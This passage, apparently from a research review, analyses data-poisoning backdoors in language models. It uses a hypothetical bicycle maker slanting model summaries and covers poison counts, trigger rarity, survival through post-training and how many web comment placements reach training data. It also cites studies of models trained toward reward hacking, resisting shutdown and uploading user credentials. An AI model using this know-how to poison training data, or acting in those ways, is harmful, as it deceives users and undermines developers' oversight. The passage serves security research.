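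They also tried five runs with 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The runs used different sizes and triggers, and none of the finished agents produced the command.

Another run makes it hard to say how many poisoned documents the attack needs. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a smaller corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8% with the planted trigger, five times the average for models of the same size that had seen about ten times as many poisoned documents. For the more successful natural trigger, Hu and colleagues tested the largest model only with 250 poisoned documents and with the full number, so the number it needs could be anywhere between the two.

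### A belief or a response pattern

Hu and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that demonstrations teach a response pattern, while a stated rule teaches a belief about what the situation requires. Clean post-training can overwrite the pattern by showing the agent other responses in similar situations. But it never contradicts the belief while teaching the agent to use its tools, so the agent can still act on that belief.

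The results fit this account, since the models learned the rule from prose and applied it in a conversation format absent from the poison. But none of the experiments tested whether the models believed the rule. Hu and colleagues didn't ask the models what ought to happen at one of the company's file paths, or check whether a document contradicting the rule would stop the behaviour. After fine-tuning, the largest model's backdoor worked almost as well on file paths missing from the poison (92.0%) as on those included in it (92.2%), so the model had learned a general pattern. But the much weaker backdoor from demonstrations also worked as well on new paths as on included ones, so this result doesn't show whether the model learned a belief or only a pattern of response.

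Two other differences between the sets of poison could each account for some of the gap. The demonstrations were all conversations, in formats that didn't match the agent's, and the stated rules came in a wider range of writing styles.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested whether language models believe false facts after being fine-tuned on documents that assert them, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F. The tests checked whether a model used the false fact when reasoning about something else, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, whether it defended the fact in an argument, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. Many of the implanted facts passed these tests, whereas models that had only read a false fact in their prompt often gave it up under pressure. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity,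 remained fragile even after fine-tuning.

This makes Hu and colleagues' explanation more plausible, although Slocum and colleagues worked with much larger models that had already finished their training. It also suggests another reason the natural trigger did better. A company's machines might well need a certain installation script, but it would be strange to need one because of a row of punctuation marks. If the models were learning beliefs, the stranger rule should have been harder to implant.

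### Where demonstrations survive

Demonstrations worked much better in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the earlier study from which Hu and colleagues took their design. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, for models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their poison consisted of conversations, and three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean fine-tuning and preference training. One made the model produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and had a clear effect even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Another made the model repeat its confidential instructions. The attack that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Its trigger often made the model's replies incoherent, but no less safe by the researchers' measure.

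The failed attacks in both studies targeted behaviour that post-training also covered. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained their models on safe replies to harmful requests, which is the behaviour the failed attack was meant to change. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on about 68,000 examples of command-line and coding work, which gave those models a lot of practice at the task the backdoor interfered with. Neither study's post-training taught a model how to respond to a trigger for gibberish. This supports the first half of Hu and colleagues' explanation, that clean training overwrites a response pattern when it covers the same situations.

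The remaining attack is the closest to the Velbrook case. In the poisoned conversations, a user compared two products, such as two makes of printer, and the assistant always preferred the same one. Afterwards, the models tended to favour that product when asked new questions about the same pair. The attack had no separate trigger, but since it affected anyone who asked about those products, their names worked much like natural triggers. The test was easy, however, because it only checked which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability. Zhang, Rando and colleagues call this attack "belief manipulation", although they carried it out with demonstrations, so the distinction between a belief and a response pattern may not be very clear.

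### Can a stated rule produce outputs that fit the input?

Stating a rule saves the attacker hardly any writing when the output is a fixed command, because a program can paste the same command into every demonstration. It would save much more when the output depends on context, but Hu and colleagues' results don't show that stating a rule works for such outputs. The model always produces the same command, even though the attacker can change the script on the server at any time.

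Older experiments show that training a model on a stated rule can, at least in principle, make it produce outputs that fit the input. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answered every question in German, and another gave the opposite of any adjective. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question and checked whether it responded as that chatbot would. The name worked like a trigger, and most of the correct outputs depended on the question.

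Training on repeated copies of a single description had no clear effect. When the data contained many rewordings of each description, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, behaved as described 17% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Small models could learn to repeat a description but were much worse at acting on it. Berglund and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was already familiar with the tasks, such as answering in German. Models can also already write favourable summaries, so the Velbrook's maker would not need to teach a new skill. But 17% is a low rate for an attack, and these models had no clean post-training after fine-tuning.

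A rule has even less effect when the training data also contains demonstrations of the opposite. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) fine-tuned a chatbot on conversations in which it refused to give medical advice, together with statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. The statements multiplied the odds of advice about those parts by about 1.8. That would raise a 1% chance to slightly under 2%, although the paper gives the result as 3%. In a second task, the effect grew surprisingly little between models with 330 million and 175 billion parameters. A developer's data contains many honest summaries, which would similarly weaken a rule about the Velbrook, even if none of them mentioned the bicycle.

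Describing a behaviour in training documents can also affect longer answers. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, trained models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One test asked for a persuasive phone review, and another model checked whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. This is very close to what the Velbrook's maker wants. Across all such tasks, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% in the largest model and from 4.1% to 7.2% in a version of Claude Haiku.

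Realistic post-training removed most of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as deception, and left only slight increases in ordinary reward hacking. Hu, Wright and colleagues had also trained the models on about 150 million tokens of these documents with no other text mixed in. An attacker who can only put documents on the web couldn't do that.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, about 1% of the pretraining data consisted of documents about AI systems that behaved badly in particular situations, for example by resisting shutdown. On multiple-choice questions about those situations, the share of bad choices rose only from 45% to 51%, and on questions that the documents didn't cover, it stayed at 40%. After post-training, the model made fewer bad choices than one trained without these documents. Documents about well-behaved systems had a much larger effect, cutting the share of bad choices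 from 45% to 9%, and most of that improvement survived post-training.

Neither of these studies used a trigger, so their results concern a model's general behavior, not backdoors. On current evidence, the Velbrook's maker would do better to spend a few dollars having a model write demonstrations than to rely on a stated rule. This might change with larger models. Size helped in the experiments by Berglund and colleagues and in the pretraining experiments, but Meinke and Evans found that it made little difference.

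### Poison that omits the trigger or the behaviour

Some researchers have even left the trigger, the target output or both out of the poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. Less than 0.005% of the data was poisoned. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset find out whether a developer had trained on it.

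Bouaziz and colleagues counted a success when the correct token was among the model's 20 most likely choices, which is much easier than writing out the response. By that measure, a model with 1.4 billion parameters got all of a five-token response right, and one with 135 million got 20% of it. An ordinary text-quality filter marked every piece of the poison as poor, so it was easy to find. The method also wouldn't save the Velbrook's maker any writing, because the exact response is needed before the poison can be made. Bouaziz and colleagues used random tokens for the response, which took no effort to write.

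A model can also pass on a behaviour through text that seems unrelated to it. In subliminal learning, a model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. If that is right, the effect shouldn't be a concern in pretraining. In *Homeopathic Learning*, number sequences passed on a backdoor in a similar way, but only when the model that wrote them already had it.

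Sometimes a model extends a backdoor to triggers that were not in the poison, as Hu and colleagues' agents did with new file paths. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a reference to one section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to react to any similar reference, but tests with 42 phrases showed that it had learned a narrower trigger. One likely reason for the difference is that Hu and colleagues' poison contained many different paths, while this model had learned from a single phrase.

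The Velbrook's maker would have a similar problem with users who don't type the bicycle's name. Berglund and colleagues tested something like this. They trained models on separate documents that said Latent had made Pangolin and that Pangolin answered in German, then asked for "Latent's AI assistant". A model had to combine the two facts to respond correctly, and the best one did so only 9% of the time across the seven chatbots. A rule about the Velbrook might therefore have little effect when a user asks about the company's new electric bicycle.

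## Whether a rare trigger is easier for a model to learn

A new name makes poisoned examples harder to write, but it may also make each one more effective. If nobody else has written about the Velbrook, a model learns about the name only from the attacker's text. A famous bicycle also appears in thousands of honest articles and reviews, which teach the model to treat it normally.

### Competition from clean examples

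Xu and colleagues call it a "collision" when training data contains both clean and poisoned examples of the same trigger, because the model then learns two conflicting outputs. They measured the effect of collisions on their German-to-English translation attacks by adding different numbers of clean and poisoned examples to a training set of about 197,000 sentence pairs. They counted an attack as successful only when the translation contained the exact malicious phrase.

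When the data contained no clean pairs for the trigger, very little poison was enough to implant the backdoor. For "help refugees", 16 poisoned pairs, or 0.008% of the data, made the model write "stop refugees" in more than 60% of the test sentences. For "immigrant", the success rate rose most steeply between 16 and 32 pairs, where doubling the poison multiplied the rate by more than five. Each further increase in poison had a smaller effect.

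Xu and colleagues had removed the clean pairs for "immigrant" from the dataset. Adding 16 clean pairs, about half the original number, roughly doubled the number of poisoned pairs needed for an 80% success rate. With 1,024 clean pairs for "help refugees", the success rate rose most steeply between 512 and 1,024 poisoned pairs, whereas without clean pairs most of the rise came between 2 and 16.

The absolute numbers of poisoned and clean pairs affected which translation the model produced more than their ratio did. When the data contained equal numbers of both, the attack worked better with 128 of each than with 16, and better still with 1,024. This is probably because 16 examples of each are too few for the model to learn either translation well. In a related experiment, models that saw four or fewer clean pairs during fine-tuning failed to produce even the word "immigrant". Rarity therefore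 also has a drawback for the attacker, because clean examples compete with the poison but also teach the model how to use the word.

A model can learn some of how to translate a trigger word from the poisoned examples themselves. As Xu and colleagues added more of these examples, translations of sentences about immigrants improved in overall quality, and they improved sooner when the data contained no clean pairs for the trigger word. The researchers point out that a developer who noticed the improvement might trust the attacker's web pages more.

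They also attacked a much larger system, which used the design that had won a 2019 translation competition. They trained it from scratch on 29.6 million sentence pairs, including 6,356 clean pairs for "immigrant". The middle column of the table gives the share of pairs containing the trigger that were poisoned. A model that reproduced the mixture in its training data would make the malicious translation at about that rate.

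| Poisoned pairs | Poisoned share of pairs with the trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 7% | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 14% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 39% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 56% | 96.4% |

The smallest amount of poison produced the malicious translation less often than its share of the pairs would suggest, but larger amounts produced it much more often than theirs would. The malicious translation therefore became dominant well before the poisoned pairs outnumbered the clean ones. The test may have favoured the attacker somewhat, because the poisoned pairs and the test sentences came from the same collections of text, while the clean pairs came from a slightly different set.

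Even so, the attacker needed about 2,000 poisoned pairs to succeed half the time, compared with a few dozen at most in the small experiments without collisions. The larger system also had 150 times as much training data, so the clean pairs for "immigrant" may not explain the whole difference.

### Clean data that doesn't contain the trigger

Experiments on language models suggest that the total amount of clean data matters little. Souly and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor needed no more poison as the training data grew. They also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate. If this holds more widely, the Velbrook's maker could ignore the huge amount of text on other subjects and worry only about honest text that mentions the Velbrook.

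Clean examples without the trigger can even help the attacker, as the earlier experiments on diluted poison showed. *Homeopathic Learning* reports a more extreme case, in which the trigger was the name Michael. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for prompts that mentioned Michael. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the second model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Without the clean lists, even twenty times as much poison produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

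Number lists are an unusual form of poison, but the effect also appeared with ordinary words. In another experiment, 600 examples answered Michael's requests for a bird species with names that had gone out of use since the 1830s. A model trained only on these examples sounded like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the training data also included 20,000 examples that gave other users modern bird names, the figure was 71.9%.

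A trigger doesn't have to be rare in the language as a whole. Michael is a very common name, but in the fine-tuning data it appeared only in poisoned examples, so no clean examples conflicted with it. Yan and colleagues' attack on answers about Joe Biden fits the same pattern. The model must have read a great deal about Biden during pretraining, but a few dozen poisoned fine-tuning examples were still enough. Even a famous name can apparently work as a rare trigger if it seldom appears in the data for the poisoned stage of training.

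A new product would give the attacker both advantages. The training data would contain many honest summaries about other bicycles, which provide the contrast, and none about the Velbrook to compete with the poisoned ones.

### Rare words in the trigger

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of trigger frequency in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* They fine-tuned three small models to describe pieces of Java code in English. The trigger was a line of code that never runs, and the target output was a single fixed sentence. They made 96 versions of the trigger that differed only in one word, and each version's word appeared in between 0.1% and 1% of the 10,000 training examples. For each version, they trained each model with ten poisoned examples.

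Triggers with rarer words tended to work better, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between a word's frequency and the trigger's success rate was −0.40 in one model, −0.22 in another and −0.11 in the third. Frequency therefore accounted for about 16% of the variation in success rate (the squared correlation) in the first model and 5% or less in the others. In the third model, every version of the trigger worked more than 88% of the time, so frequency could make little difference.

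Wang and colleagues also tried six Greek letters and emojis that never appeared in the training data. Across the three models, 17 of these 18 runs had a higher success rate than average. This supports the idea that an unseen trigger is easier to learn, though "Velbrook" is less strange than an emoji in the middle of a program. A language model would probably process the name as two or three fragments that also occur in other words.

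The length of the trigger made a bigger difference. With five poisoned examples, the attack's average success rate on one model was 2.4% when the trigger added one to five words and 29.6% when it added six to ten. Models also learned a fixed trigger more easily than one that changed from example to example. A product name is fixed but short, and an attacker who lengthened it would miss the users who type only the name.

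*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found a similar but less consistent pattern in models that classify film reviews. It tested four trigger words with roughly similar meanings, from "strong", the most common in the data, to "vigorous", the rarest. Backdoors with rarer triggers worked better by the main measure of success, but two other measures, which tested unseen words and paraphrased text, showed no clear link with frequency.

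A backdoor tied to a rare phrase can still appear when the phrase is absent. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), short medical phrases made poor triggers for this reason, even though they were rare in large collections of text. Longer phrases with a fixed structure confined the behaviour to prompts with the trigger, although some of their parts were more common. The experiments covered only nine triggers, and the paper leaves the reason for the difference to future work. For the Velbrook's maker, this failure would mean a summariser that also flattered competing bicycles.

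### Rare words in the output

Rarity also seems to help when the unusual words are in the output. Xu and colleagues tried to make a translation model insert each of ten adjectives, such as "honest", "courageous" and "unskilled", before "immigrants", using 32 poisoned pairs per adjective. Adjectives that were rarer in the training data generally worked better, with a correlation of −0.47 between frequency and success. They suggest this is because the model learns to produce a rare word mostly from the poisoned examples. Positive and negative adjectives worked about equally well.

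The AutoPoison experiments in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* also suggest that models learn rare names more easily. The researchers tried to make a model mention McDonald's, an obscure restaurant, a fictional brand called Snake Emporium and a link to a YouTube video. All four appeared in the model's answers more often after poisoning, and the fictional brand had the largest effect. The paper doesn't explain why. With only one example of each kind, the cause could be something about the name other than its rarity, such as its ambiguous meaning.

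Snake Emporium was part of the output, not a trigger, so it is a poor comparison for a new product like the Velbrook. The result is more relevant to a competitor who wants a model to recommend an unknown brand, and has little relevance to favourable summaries, which consist mostly of common words.

### Why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found no pattern

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared common, rare and invented triggers for making a model write favourable summaries. They ranked the capitalised words and pairs of words in the BBC articles by frequency. For both words and pairs, they drew three at random from the 500 most common and three from those that occurred between 10 and 100 times. They took the invented triggers from a list of joke names. The table shows how much each trigger raised the share of positive summaries.

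| Kind of trigger | Increase for each of three triggers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Common words | 28.3, 28.5, 28.9 |
| Common pairs of words | 9.7, 10.4, 10.7 |
| Rare words | 9.0, 11.3, 29.5 |
| Rare pairs of words | 8.4, 10.8, 27.5 |
| Invented names | 21.6, 26.8, 27.9 |

The increases fall into two groups, 8 to 12 points and 21 to 30 points, and both include common and rare triggers. ROUGE-1 fell by 1.5 to 2.4 points in the runs with large increases, and typically by 0.8 or 0.9 in the runs with small ones. An algorithm set the balance between accurate summaries and positive ones separately in each run. It may have weighted spin more heavily in some runs than in others, which would explain the two groups without any effect of trigger frequency.

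Their method also made a name's natural frequency unlikely to matter. It put the trigger into a copy of every training article, so the model saw an enormous number of triggered inputs whether the name was "Twitter" or "Marsha Mellow". A hundred honest articles about a rare name would barely change that total. Because the spin came from the classifier, the attack didn't depend on written examples outweighing honest ones.

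An attacker who can only add data has neither advantage. If they supply 50 poisoned examples, 50 clean ones could matter a great deal. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov poisoned a dataset with generated summaries but didn't repeat that experiment with triggers of different frequencies.

A direct test would train several large language models on the same poisoned documents and vary only the number of clean documents that mention the trigger. Nobody seems to have published one. The main experiments by Souly and colleagues come close in scale, but they varied the total amount of clean data. The evidence that rare triggers are easier to learn therefore comes mostly from small translation, classification and code models, and from attacks whose outputs were fixed or nearly fixed.

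### Who supplies the trigger

A rare trigger can be either a planted string or a new product name, such as that of the Velbrook bicycle. Before the product launches, neither appears in other text by chance. The attacker supplies the planted string and wants it to stay rare, so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. But the Velbrook's maker relies on customers to supply the product name, so the backdoor is useful only if many people mention the bicycle.

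A backdoor can also respond to a word in the model's own earlier answer, as in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026). The researchers chose "dormant" as the trigger because it was uncommon in three collections of chatbot conversations, but the model would readily write it when a user raised certain subjects. They wanted a rare word to prevent accidental activation, not to make the backdoor easier to learn.

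A trigger's absence from clean data also doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will work well. The row of punctuation marks that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger worked far less often than the file paths they used.

### How a new name stops being rare

A product's name stops being rare if the product succeeds, whereas a meaningless string can remain rare for years. Suppose a developer finishes collecting data in March, the Velbrook goes on sale in April and the model comes out in June. If the attacker published the poison before March, it will be the model's only training data about the bicycle when customers begin to ask about it. The developer's next model will train on data that also includes reviews, news reports and owners' complaints. The old poison may still be online, but it will be only part of what that model learns about the bicycle, and the attacker may have to keep adding more.

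The order in which a model sees poisoned and honest text also matters. Xu and colleagues poisoned translation models during pretraining and then fine-tuned them on clean data that included honest translations of the trigger. Averaged over different amounts of poison, the malicious translation then appeared in at most 3% of test sentences, and in almost none for most amounts of clean data. Honest text about the Velbrook could therefore weaken the backdoor more if it came later than if it were mixed in from the start.

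That result may not hold for every language model. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining became more effective after clean fine-tuning, but their fine-tuning data, unlike the data in the translation experiments, wasn't designed to teach the correct response to the trigger.

The order of training can also favour the attacker. When Xu and colleagues put clean pairs into pretraining and poisoned the fine-tuning data, the clean pairs gave less protection than they did in a single round of training. When they fine-tuned the finished version of the large translation system, 32 poisoned pairs brought the success rate to nearly 80%, although the system had already learned to translate "immigrant" from thousands of clean pairs. Reaching that rate had taken between 2,048 and 4,096 poisoned pairs when they trained the same design from scratch. The Velbrook could therefore become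 famous and still be an easy target for someone who can poison fine-tuning data that rarely mentions it.

### Trigger frequency and type of output

Collisions are probably less severe for favourable summaries than for translations. A German phrase translated once as "help refugees" and once as "stop refugees" gives the model two incompatible answers. An honest summary of a report about strong Velbrook sales is already favourable, so it doesn't conflict with the poison. Only honest summaries of bad news conflict with it, and the web contains many more reviews than articles paired with summaries. However, a model can memorise a fixed output, whereas it has to learn a general tendency to write favourable summaries that suit each article, which may take more examples.

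The table compares how hard poisoned data is to write with how hard it is for the model to learn from. The entries on learning favourable summaries are partly guesses because this hasn't been tested directly.

| | Fixed output, such as a stock refusal | Context-dependent output, such as a favourable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or new trigger | Writing is easy, because a program can insert the name into existing text. Learning is probably easiest here, because no clean examples compete. | Writing is hardest here without a text generator, because both the articles and the summaries are missing. Learning is probably easier than for a famous name. |
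| Common trigger | Writing is easy, and there is plenty of real text to adapt. Learning is harder if the same training data contains many clean examples. | Articles already exist, but someone or something still has to write the slanted summaries. Learning may be harder, though not all honest summaries conflict with the poison. |

The top right cell is the case that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov thought impractical. A text generator now removes most of the difficulty of writing the poisoned text, and there is still little competing text. For an attacker with a generator, a new product may therefore be an easier target than a famous one, at least until people start reviewing it.

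## How many poisoned documents are needed and how many reach training

Even an easy target requires some minimum amount of poison, which has to reach the training data. Before 2025, researchers usually expressed this minimum as a share of the data. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share is 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If attackers needed a fixed share, they would have to produce more text whenever developers enlarged their datasets.

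### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that ratio. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

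The gibberish backdoor counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor also tended to appear after the model had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents in each run, regardless of the amount of clean text.

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, fits this result. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked when 0.001% of the data (1 million tokens) was poisoned, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In the later experiments, 100 poisoned documents contained about 168,000 tokens, and 250 contained about 420,000. Both studies therefore put the minimum for a gibberish backdoor between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens.

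Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on data that was 0.1% to 5% poison. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. But the language switch probably took more examples than the gibberish backdoor. In one experiment, the model learned it well after four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples each, or about 4,000 examples in total. Concentrating the poison this way made each example less effective, so fewer might be enough if they were spread across more batches.

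The same pattern appeared in the fine-tuning experiments mentioned earlier, in which a trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. The researchers fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), where $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Solving for $\beta$ gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a chosen success rate:

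$$\beta = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/\text{ASR})}{\ln (1/0.86)}$$

The dataset size $n$ appears only in the term $\ln \ln n$, which grows extremely slowly. If $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000, this term rises from 1.93 to 2.44, and the attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples at any success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

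The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. A 16-fold increase in the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model, cut the number needed from 90 to 20. The developer chooses the learning rate, so an attacker who can only add data has to guess how many poisoned examples will be enough.

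### What a fixed count does to the cost of writing

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the time needed to write the poisoned documents grows with the dataset. At five minutes per document, writing the 3.5 million needed for a dataset like Olmo 3's by hand would take about 290,000 hours, compared with 21 hours for 250. A text generator makes it possible to produce millions of documents, but isn't needed for 250. If 250 favourable summaries were enough, one person could write them in about 60 hours at 15 minutes each.

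The main experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough. Random text is the easiest output to write and probably among the easiest to learn, because the model only has to produce nonsense when the trigger appears. To write a favourable summary, the model has to read the article and decide what to emphasise. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than today's leading models, and that their result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of leaking data.

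Their other two backdoors are closer to the Velbrook's case, because the outputs depended on the input. A translation program wrote the German passages, and a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused harmful requests wrote the answers to them. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, so the rule isn't limited to random text. The models could already write some German or answer questions, and the poison mainly taught them when to do it, as it would with favourable summaries. A few dozen to a few hundred fine-tuning examples therefore seems a reasonable guess for the Velbrook, consistent with the 52 examples in Yan and colleagues' attack on answers about Joe Biden. For pretraining data, there is no comparable measurement for summaries.

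### Backdoors that need more

Later experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed can be much higher. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model upload the user's credentials whenever the system message gave the year as 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by the share of poisoned examples.

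Near this threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who supplies the data and never sees the training can't rerun it if the attack works poorly.

The trigger is a more likely reason that this backdoor needed so many examples than the complexity of the output, which was always the same upload command. Each poisoned conversation had a clean twin that differed only in the year and the added command, so the model had to learn that one small part of the date mattered. A new name such as "Velbrook" should be easier to learn. The clean twins also helped to keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean twins as poisoned examples, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models produced the command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with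 only 7 of 27 when there were more poisoned examples than clean twins.

Differences between models add to the uncertainty. Hughes and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was the easiest of their six models to backdoor into complying with harmful requests. But a backdoor meant to make it misclassify text succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time, although the same attack worked almost every time on two smaller models. A number measured for one behaviour may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same model.

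Output length also seems to matter. *PoisonForge* (2026) measured how well models learn to insert particular names and other details into their answers from only ten poisoned examples. The attack worked less well when the answers were long, because the model had to keep writing coherently and the inserted detail was a smaller part of the text. Examples that mentioned the name five times were about twice as effective as those that mentioned it once. A one-sentence summary should therefore be an easier target than a long product review, in which the slant may affect only a few phrases.

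When Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining, even 2,500 poisoned documents produced only a trace of the behaviour they wanted, which is a reason not to treat 250 documents as a general threshold.

### A theory of why so little poison can work

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation using a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, moves those points a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, and gives them the wrong label. The movement is the trigger, and $\alpha$ is its strength. The theory describes how strong the trigger must be as $\pi$ gets smaller.

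How strong the trigger must be depends on whether the model can learn new features, meaning new ways of combining its inputs. If it can't, the required strength grows in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$ as the poisoned share $\pi$ shrinks, so cutting that share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can, it learns a feature that detects the trigger, and the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong. Experiments on small image datasets also showed that models that learn features can be backdoored with weaker triggers.

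This helps explain why a tiny share of poison can be enough, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow. In the theory, the trigger must still get stronger as the share of poison falls. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for all their models, though the share fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and the largest. Under the more favourable formula, the largest model would need a trigger about twice as strong as the smallest. Larger models may not need the stronger trigger because they learn more from each example, but the theory covers only one model size.

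### From a web page to the training data

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but an attacker who publishes text on the web can't be sure it will get there. Early estimates covered a few known sources. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the altered text could make up 0.27% of the training data for the first OLMo models, since Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data. Wikipedia matters less in newer datasets. It accounts for only 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, although the 4.3% figure may be a share of text rather than of documents.

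Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for public comments on such pages, meaning the chance that a comment ends up in the final training data. They posted nothing on real sites. They took stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own text, and processed the pages with the software used for Dolma 3. The estimate is the product of three numbers:

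$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first is the share of 181,857 sampled pages that had comments. The second is the share of comments that remained after software extracted the page's text. The third is the share of the remaining pages that passed the filters. Of these pages, 28.8% passed general rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed language checks, and 47.1% of those that remained passed a quality classifier.

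Each attempted placement therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts (250 divided by 0.0013).

The filters removed most of the pages, but there is little sign that they detected the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with poisoned comments passed 5.5% of the time, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Repeatedly revising the comments to get past the filters didn't help much. The filters evaluate whole pages, and a short comment is usually a small part of one.

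Advertisements were a much less effective route than comments. None of the more than one million advertising slots in the stored pages contained an advertisement's text, because browsers load that text separately. If the Velbrook's maker bought ordinary online advertising, almost none of the advertisements' wording would reach a dataset built this way.

### How far to trust the figure of 190,000

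Nearly 97% of the 190,000 placements are attempts on pages with no comments, and only about 6,300 are on pages that have them. But the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments. In the same study's survey of comment systems, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the total would rise to about 820,000 placements. Site owners may also delete the comments before a crawler arrives, which can't be detected from stored pages. Graf and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, and add that the large AI companies may collect and filter pages differently.

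A bigger problem is that the calculation divides the number of poisoned documents needed for one kind of text by the survival rate of another. The threshold of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of random text. The survival rate comes from comments that were fluent questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. Random text would probably pass the quality filters less often, and 250 short comments might have much less effect than 250 long documents.

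Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had already passed the filters. Only 1.2% of the random-text passages survived the rewriting, compared with 65.3% of the claims that one brand or thing was better than another. With this step included, an attacker would need about 285,000 placements to get 250 such claims into the data. Getting in 250 passages of random text would take more than 15 million placements, even if random text passed all the other filters as easily as fluent comments.

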